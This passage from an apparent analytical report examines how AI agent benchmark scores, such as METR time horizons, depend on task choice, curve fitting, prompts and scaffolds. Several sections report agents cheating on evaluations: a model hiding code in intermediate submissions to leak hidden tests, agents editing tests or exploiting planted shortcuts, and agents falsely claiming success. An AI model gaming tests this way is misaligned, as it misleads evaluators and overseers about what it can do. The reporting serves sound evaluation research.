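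| 55% | 16.8 hours | 15.2 hours |
| 60% | 23.6 hours | 19.4 hours |

With the lower slope, gaining five percentage points on 12-hour tasks multiplies the horizon by 1.4, and gaining ten nearly doubles it. If the whole curve shifts so that success on 12-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%, success on one-hour tasks rises from about 82% to 84%, and success on five-minute tasks rises by less than one point. An agent's time horizon could therefore grow by 40% while its average score on the suite rose by two or three points.

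Run variance can be that large, but METR's repeated attempts at each task average out much of it. The shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem.

### Too few hard tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model can do and enough that it can't. It had few tasks that the strongest models of 2026 couldn't do. METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and it had timed people on only five of them. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

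In an invented comparison, one model has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and another has a horizon of 24 hours and a slope of 0.5. Their success rates on one-hour tasks differ by about one percentage point, which no realistic test would detect. On tasks of 8 to 30 hours, the rates differ by 7 to 11 points, but with only 31 such tasks, the standard error from task sampling alone can be as much as 9 points. The data could easily fit either curve, although one horizon is twice the other.

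METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It creates a resampled suite by drawing at random, with repeats allowed, from the task families, then from the tasks within them, and then from the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this suite and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. If a resampled suite includes few of the tasks the model failed, the curve may not cross 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task.

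| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

The first four rows come from METR's January announcement and predate a March correction that lowered some of its estimates. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

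The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it a better measurement, because a bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite and can't show how the model would do on a 50-hour task. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

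METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to something like 8 or 20. Earlier models had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. It adds that the task topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even inadvertently, by training on similar material.

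Adding more long tasks helps narrow the interval. In January, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the models also improved quickly, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

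The intervals also overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. They include the variation that would come from drawing a completely different set of tasks, but all the models in the table attempted largely the same tasks.

### The analyst's share of the result

METR's intervals cover the choice of tasks within a suite and chance variation between attempts, but not decisions about how to build the suite or analyse the results.

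When METR changed the suite in January, several estimates moved a long way. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the movement to random noise and to the new tasks, which it thinks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The models had not changed, so a cut-off written for the old suite would have meant something different on the new one.

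In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes, using a common technique called regularisation, which kept the curves flatter than the data warranted. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Even without a mistake, the shape of the curve is a matter of judgement. The logistic equation predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Because a steep curve makes even a few such failures extremely improbable, they make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly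 doubled, to over two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and about 2 at the 80% level. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve and checked how well it predicted the missing results. Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions, and it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that a shared slope outperformed METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. That is a good argument for the lower figure, though a method that predicts well across the whole suite isn't necessarily the most accurate at the upper end of its task lengths.

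About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have encountered them in training. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most other models' time horizons by no more than 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on public tasks came from four machine-learning problems, which Opus 4.5 solved 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 solved 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the results legitimate and sees them as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

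Errors in the human times may be a larger problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest probably include some whose times were overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR added artificial errors to the human times, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR puts little weight on the exact number, because the same amount of added error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

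| Analysis of the same tests of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method after the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| Success assumed on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours |

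The second row is an experiment that METR doesn't propose as a method, but an analyst could defend any of the others. Most of METR's alternatives lower the estimate but keep it within the original interval, and the last row's estimate is at the interval's lower end.

Correcting for failed human attempts would have the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people gave up on can have the same human time as one that everybody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for forecasters, who care about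 the trend, but a capability trigger would depend on a particular model's horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether adding an hour to a time horizon, or even doubling it, represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Using results from 26 models, they replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cut-off in the flat region would be especially unstable, because a tiny change in success rate would move a model across it. The leading models of 2026 are well past that region, but small or older models are not.

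### When an agent cheats

A scoring rule made the largest difference of any analysis choice. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

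| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three results come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. Counting attempts as failures when the model cheated can understate what it can do, because it may have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

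METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art from other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend. An authority bound by a cut-off of, say, 24 hours could not have settled the matter that way. It would have needed a rule for scoring cheating before the test began, and the result would still have depended on how well the testers could detect cheating, since any they miss counts as success. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

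Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, describes a smaller gap. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours when the exploits are counted.

### The November 2026 update

METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

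The longer tasks address the shortage that made the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview so uncertain. If they work as the January expansion did, they should narrow the intervals for models of that strength. The same uncertainty would return for later models that solve most of these tasks too.

Longer tasks are less likely to fix the errors in measuring how long tasks take people. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates, and timing people on such work is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, assuming METR could find a programmer free for several weeks. Longer tasks also don't settle how to score an agent that cheats.

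The open-ended tasks address a different criticism, that the older suite covered only work a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

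Tests like these cover more of what an autonomous system would have to do at work, but they make the score depend on the grader. Two researchers may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is useful, whereas a program that checks code applies the same test every time. An authority repeating the measurement would need to know how often qualified graders agree, as well as specifying the details of the tasks and the curve.

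## Prompt wording and task instructions

An authority could fix the tasks, the scaffold's code and the number of runs and still change the result by rewriting the prompt. Part of the prompt is specific to each task, such as the report of a wrong date in the calendar library. The rest is the same for every task and covers what tools the agent has, how it must submit its work and what it must not do.

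A prompt sets the wording of the task, the form the answer must take, what the agent knows about its time, budget and grading, and what the agent may not do. Any of these can determine whether a long attempt succeeds. If the calendar report says only that the date is wrong, the agent has to guess the right date, and its guess may fail the hidden tests. An agent that pastes a correct repair into a message instead of saving it to the file scores 0. An agent that thinks time is short may submit without checking its work. An agent told to report problems to a person may stop and wait for a reply, which never comes in an automated test.

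There is little controlled evidence on how much prompt wording changes agents' scores. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* that researchers have studied sensitivity to wording mainly in tasks that require a single reply.

### Rewording the task

The largest reported effects are old and come from question sets. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models look much steadier on such tests. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA tested three open-weight models with prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the question, running each prompt eight times. The standard deviation between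 the prompts' average scores was 0.3 to 1.9 points on three sets of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 76 points is the widest gap anyone found and a standard deviation describes a typical one, but the difference between them is too large for that to explain all of it.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test for coding agents in *RealSWE*. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and had an AI model rewrite each formal bug report or feature request in the casual style of real users, keeping all the information. Four models attempted both versions three times with the same minimal scaffold. The change of style moved scores by between −1.6 and +0.9 points on bug fixes and between −3.9 and +0.7 points on feature requests. None of the eight differences was statistically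 significant.

Wording can still affect individual tasks. Suppose rewording randomly raises or lowers the chance of success on each task by about 20 percentage points. Over 381 tasks, most of these changes cancel out, and the average moves by only about 20/√381, or 1 point. Over 30 tasks, it would move by almost 4. Changing an instruction that every task shares may push the agent in the same direction each time, in which case the effects don't cancel out.

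Leaving information out had a much larger effect than changing the style. When Kim, Gwon and colleagues removed the description of the correct behaviour from bug reports that otherwise stated only the problem, each of the four models lost 7.1 to 8.9 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, or the details of the user's computer, caused no significant loss.

One study found that 88% of 718 real requests to coding agents gave the problem and little else, compared with 7% of a benchmark's tasks. When the researchers built a version of the benchmark with the same mix of information as the real requests, all seven models they tested scored 4.0 to 8.0 points lower. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, though it led the third-placed model by only half a point. A tester could reasonably choose either version, depending on whether the score should measure the agent's work from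 a full specification or from an ordinary request. The study didn't include any of the strongest models available at the time.

Small models can be far more fragile. Kim, Song and colleagues rewrote 226 instructions in 29 ways each for ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent moves household objects around. "Put a book in sidetable" became, for example, "put a novel in the end table". Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original value, mostly because of synonyms for the objects. Models with 7 billion parameters could match nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right object when they saw a full list, but in the simulation they often came across the right object and didn't pick it up.

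Some of the 29 rewordings are arguably different instructions. One type is a question, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?", and an agent that only answers it has not obviously failed. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, and many of the agents had trained on ALFWorld's fixed phrases, so the results are weak evidence about leading commercial models.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote five paraphrases of each of 165 research and reasoning tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 54% gets 0.9. Results varied substantially among the 15 models, and the newest were modestly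 better. Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well, so paraphrasing separated them more clearly than technical faults did. The measure is weak for this purpose because a gain on one paraphrase can offset a loss on another, so an agent can get a perfect 1 even if its score differs a good deal from prompt to prompt.

Two other studies suggest that stronger models are less sensitive. In *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the separate stages of breaking into a computer system, paraphrasing each prompt once changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's results by up to 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale, and those of the stronger GPT-4o and Qwen-Max by at most 0.07. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), an analysis of 19 coding agents on 500 tasks, found that the scaffold's prompt affected behaviour less as models became more capable. However, it compared whole scaffolds, so the prompt was not the only difference.

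Newer models are therefore probably less sensitive to superficial wording than those of 2023. Nobody seems to have published how much the scores of the strongest agents of late 2026 change when only the wording varies.

### Answers in the wrong form

A grader can reject a correct answer because of its format. GAIA's grader compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and allows only some differences in formatting, so an agent that finds the right number can still fail if it submits a full sentence instead of just the number. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the customer's booking or order ended up in the right state, so the phrasing of the agent's last message matters much less.

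Long prompts make format failures more likely. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that agents broke format rules when the prompt also gave elaborate instructions on how to work. It also cites earlier findings that model families differ widely in how reliably they produce JSON, a common structured format, and that models are better at both solving and formatting when they solve the task first and format the answer afterwards. A strict format can therefore lower one developer's score more than another's on tasks that both models can solve. If testers recorded format failures separately from wrong answers, an authority could at least see how much of a low score was due to formatting.

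### What the agent knows about its time and its grader

Instructions about when to stop can determine whether an agent does any work. *Read and Ignore* (2026) put small models in simulated public-service roles and let them decide what to do. In its education scenario, under the original prompt, Qwen2.5-7B responded in 60% of runs by writing that it needed an instruction. This fell to 0% under one rewording and rose to 100% under another. Each figure comes from ten runs, but the difference between the two rewordings is too large to be chance. A graded test would probably count the runs in which the model said it needed an instruction as failures, although it might have been able to do the work.

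Some testers forbid the agent to stop before time runs out. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve a machine-learning program until a time limit. The prompt told them how to check the remaining time, ordered them never to ask whether to continue, and required them to log each experiment. Even so, of the 178 Kimi K2.5 runs that the researchers judged, 99 contained no logged experiments.

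An agent may also take more risks if it believes its score matters a lot. In pilot experiments, Prasad and colleagues told agents that the results would feature in a funding demonstration, or gave them unattainable targets and less computing time. None of these runs produced clear cheating. The pilots covered few models and few runs, so they can't rule out a moderate effect.

### Rules against cheating

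After its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR suggested that prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two experiments support this.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. A correct program fails these tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. The paper compared four prompts on short programming problems. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

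GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the problems under the loosest prompts and 1% under the strictest. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the unaltered problems, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the prompts were interchangeable.

The effect was smaller on altered SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Giving agents a way to stop and call for a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Real benchmarks also contain some faulty tests. When an agent encounters one, a strict prompt may lead it to stop and report the fault, which an automatic grader scores as a failure. A loose prompt may lead the same agent to cheat, which the grader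 scores as a success unless someone notices.

The second experiment shows that a rule against cheating can work on one model and not on another. In each machine-learning task, Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut that raised the visible score but was useless on fresh data. Seven agents made 180 runs each, and in half of the runs the prompt included a rule against relying on such shortcuts. Two AI judges decided whether each submitted program cheated.

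| Agent's model | Cheating without the rule | Cheating with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

On average, the rule reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. If an authority counted every cheating run as a failure, as METR's standard method does, GPT-5.4 could score at most 37.8% without the rule and 62.2% with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's maximum would fall from 48.9% to 40.6%. Adding one instruction could therefore reverse the two models' ranking. The tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat, so the effect on an ordinary benchmark should be smaller.

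Testers can't easily predict which instructions will matter. In a pilot on another task, two of three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 cheated. After the researchers added one line asking the agent to log its experiments, none of three runs cheated, and average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. Three runs were far too few to show what effect the added line had. The main experiment already included a logging instruction, and cheating was common anyway. When a stronger version asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, the cheating rate stayed at about 56%.

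### One official prompt or several

A regulator that wants comparable scores might prescribe one official prompt. That makes tests easier to repeat, but every score then includes whatever effect that prompt happens to have, and more runs don't remove it. Using several prompts does reduce it. Suppose an agent's expected score varies between reasonable prompts with standard deviation τ, and between runs with the same prompt with standard deviation σ. If the tester picks J prompts at random and runs each one r times on the same tasks, then

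Var(average score) = τ²/J + σ²/(J × r)

If σ is 1.5 points, the typical value for SWE-bench Verified, and τ is 3 points, a value assumed for illustration, ten runs with one prompt give a standard deviation of 3.0 points. One run with each of ten prompts gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points and costs about the same, apart from the work of writing the prompts.

The prompts have to differ in ways that matter, but ten paraphrases from the same AI model may share its patterns and so carry less information than ten independent ones. Someone must also check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Kim, Gwon and colleagues discarded 22 of their 403 candidate tasks because an AI reviewer, which they had compared with human judgments, found serious faults in how the reports had been split up or rewritten. An average across prompts describes performance under a typical prompt, but someone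 who wants to misuse a model can keep trying prompts and use the best one.

A single prompt is most misleading when it suits one developer's models. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that testers often develop scaffolds and elaborate prompts on part of SWE-bench itself, so the setup may fit the benchmark's peculiarities. A developer can also train a model on the official wording. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the standard phrases beat a 14-billion-parameter model that was not by 13.7 points (95.8% to 82.1%) when tested with those phrases, but by 1.7 points when tested with paraphrases.

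Such an advantage would also distort the relative cut-off that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. If the reference model had trained on the official phrases and the tested model had not, the tested model could fall below the cut-off even if the two were about equally capable. Collecting prompts from several developers and running every model on every prompt would reduce the bias, as long as no developer knew the exact wording in advance.

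## The choice of scaffold

The scaffold passes the prompt to the model and controls what the model sees after each step, how its text becomes an action, and when the attempt ends. Two testers who use the same prompt with different scaffolds are therefore running different tests. In published comparisons, changing the scaffold has changed a model's score by between zero and almost 50 percentage points.

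### What a scaffold controls at each step

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the loop of steps, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking results. A single step of the calendar repair involves most of them.

The scaffold assembles the model's context before the model writes anything. Goose, an open-source coding agent, includes a list of the project's files in the context, while OpenCode, a similar tool, leaves the model to look for them. If the scaffold later shortens the context and loses the result of an earlier test, the model may repeat work.

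The model then writes a tool call, often in JSON, where one missing bracket can make the call unreadable to a program. If that happens, the scaffold can end the attempt, try to repair the call, or show the model an error message and let it try again. If the call is valid, the scaffold carries it out under its own rules. For example, mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, stops any command after 30 seconds, so a test that takes a minute finishes only if the model runs it in the background.

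The scaffold must also detect when the agent has finished. A message without a tool call may mean that the repair is complete or that the model is only explaining its next step. A scaffold that always ends the run at such a message will sometimes submit unfinished work.

### How one decision changes the grade

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool-calling scaffold ends the attempt when the model writes malformed JSON, while the ReAct scaffold lets it continue. Suppose an agent has found a customer's order and checked the stock, but leaves out a bracket in the command that records the exchange. With tool-calling, the database never changes and the agent scores 0, whereas with ReAct it can write the command again and score 1.

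Retries can affect scores just as much. In ComtradeBench, a benchmark by the same researchers, an agent downloads trade records page by page from a deliberately faulty service and submits a clean table. The original scaffold fetches all the pages, repeats failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. The researchers also wrote a second scaffold that leaves those decisions to the model. On a task with duplicate records, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.00 accuracy with the original scaffold and 0.40 with the second.

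In a larger set of 30 attempts with the new scaffold, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0, although the pages started at 1. The service rejected the request with a note suggesting a retry. In 14 attempts the model eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times and then submitted an empty table. The original scaffold handled the page numbers itself, so the model could not make this mistake.

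The original scaffold also hid the differences between models, so a regulator could not have used it to tell them apart. Seven models, from Claude Fable 5 down to Llama-3.3-70B, submitted identical data and got perfect marks for accuracy. When the models made the decisions themselves, four still got perfect marks and two got zero.

A scaffold can even make the grader crash. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that two scaffolds gave agents a different version of the program Node from the one used for grading. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's version, and the grader crashed when it loaded that part. All 13 counted as failures, whether or not the agent's repair was correct.

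### Gaps of ten points or more

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with SEAL, a standard scaffold, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from a leaderboard maintained by Morph, which makes a search tool for coding agents. With SEAL, the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other, about half the 9.5-point difference between Opus 4.5's two scores.

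The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, has even larger gaps. It tests models on nine benchmarks, each with two or three scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite its results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The largest gap was for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose scores with SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing code, and the general-purpose HAL Generalist differed by nearly 48 points.

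A third example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the agent has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for the model on the same day. One used the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers. The foundation treats this harness as the fair basis for comparison. The other score used its Provider Adapter harness, which relies on context-management features designed by OpenAI.

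| Test and model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 at medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | 37.2 |

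Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on the two coding benchmarks. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the difference in score between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of at most 10 points. For the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it is at most 2.6 points.

The scaffold may not account for the whole gap, because leaderboard entries can also differ in budget, reasoning effort and internet access. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. The other 114 tasks are worth almost 16 points, more than the gap between SEAL and Claude Code. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 copied anything, but a fair comparison of scaffolds has to give them the same internet access.

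Published examples probably overstate the typical effect of changing the scaffold. Several of the cases that Zhang, Xu and colleagues list come from teams trying to improve a scaffold, and such teams have little reason to publish changes that made no difference. One team raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt, adding software between the model and its tools, and checking the results.

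### Comparisons that found little difference

Controlled comparisons of popular scaffolds often find much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, another command-line benchmark. Each model ran in three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with nearly the same system prompt and a 15-minute limit per task. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%.

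The largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, was 8 points (95% interval: 0 to 18). The study was therefore too small to rule out a scaffold effect of 10 points or more.

The agents also differed in which tasks they solved, despite their similar totals. OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts at writing a new program, compared with 38% for each of the others, but it did worse on machine-learning tasks. Each percentage comes from only 16 attempts.

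The agents also failed in different ways. Goose agents stopped without claiming success in 35 of 100 attempts and OpenCode agents in 31, but OpenHands-SDK agents did so in only 4. The OpenHands-SDK agents more often declared success when the work was wrong (14 attempts) or reached their limit of 40 turns (12). OpenCode had no turn limit, so its agents could run out of time but not turns. Some of this difference may come from how each scaffold signals that a task is finished, because Vats and Golev counted a claim of success only if the agent called a finish command.

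Token use varied far more than the pass rate. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although part of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Under a fixed token budget, a difference that large could easily affect the scores.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three families of scaffold on 100 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. An AI grader awards partial credit based on an average of 150 criteria per task. The table gives the mean score out of 100 over three runs and the standard deviation between runs.

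| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 ± 0.4 | 54.5 ± 1.5 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 ± 0.5 | 56.1 ± 0.2 |
| Goose | 52.9 ± 1.0 | 56.7 ± 0.7 |

The choice of scaffold barely changed Opus 4.6's score and changed GPT-5.2's by 2.2 points. GPT-5.2 was ahead with all three scaffolds. But partial credit can make scores look steadier than pass-or-fail grading would. An agent that makes one extra critical mistake may lose only a few points, even though the mistake makes its spreadsheet useless to a banker.

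Dan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models on all 642 remaining tasks with three scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Its last column covers the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classify as hard.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap, all tasks | Gap, hard tasks |
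|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 | 21.6 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly all the easy tasks, so the scaffold could do little to raise or lower their scores. On the hard tasks, more of which were borderline, the gap between scaffolds grew to almost 8 points for Kimi K3 and more than 21 for Inkling. (The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.) A scaffold effect measured on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a harder one.

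The crashed grader accounts for some of the gap between Kimi K3's scores with Pi and OpenCode. It affected five attempts with Pi and two with OpenCode. If all seven would otherwise have passed, the gap would shrink from 1.7 points to about 1.2.

### How 0.3% of the variance becomes several points

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. Differences between tasks explain 31.7%, differences between models 2.65%, and the match between model and scaffold 0.36%. The scaffold on its own explains only 0.29%. None of these factors explains the remaining 65.0%, which is variation between attempts.

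These are shares of the variance between single attempts, which is μ(1 − μ) for an average score of μ. A factor that explains a share s of it moves the average score by a typical amount of

√(s × μ(1 − μ))

The mean score μ across the nine combinations of model and scaffold is 0.939, so μ(1 − μ) is 0.057. The variance from the scaffold is 0.29% of that, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The variance from the model is 2.65%, which gives 3.9 points. Averaged over the three models, OpenCode scored 95.2%, mini-swe-agent 94.3% and Pi 92.2%, a range of 3 points.

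Task difficulty and luck mostly determine the result of a single attempt, but they matter much less when every combination attempts the same 642 tasks. The unexplained 65.0% of the variance contributes a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points to one combination's score. The scaffold's effect doesn't average out, because the scaffold is the same for every task. If the average score were 50% instead of 94%, a 0.29% share of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

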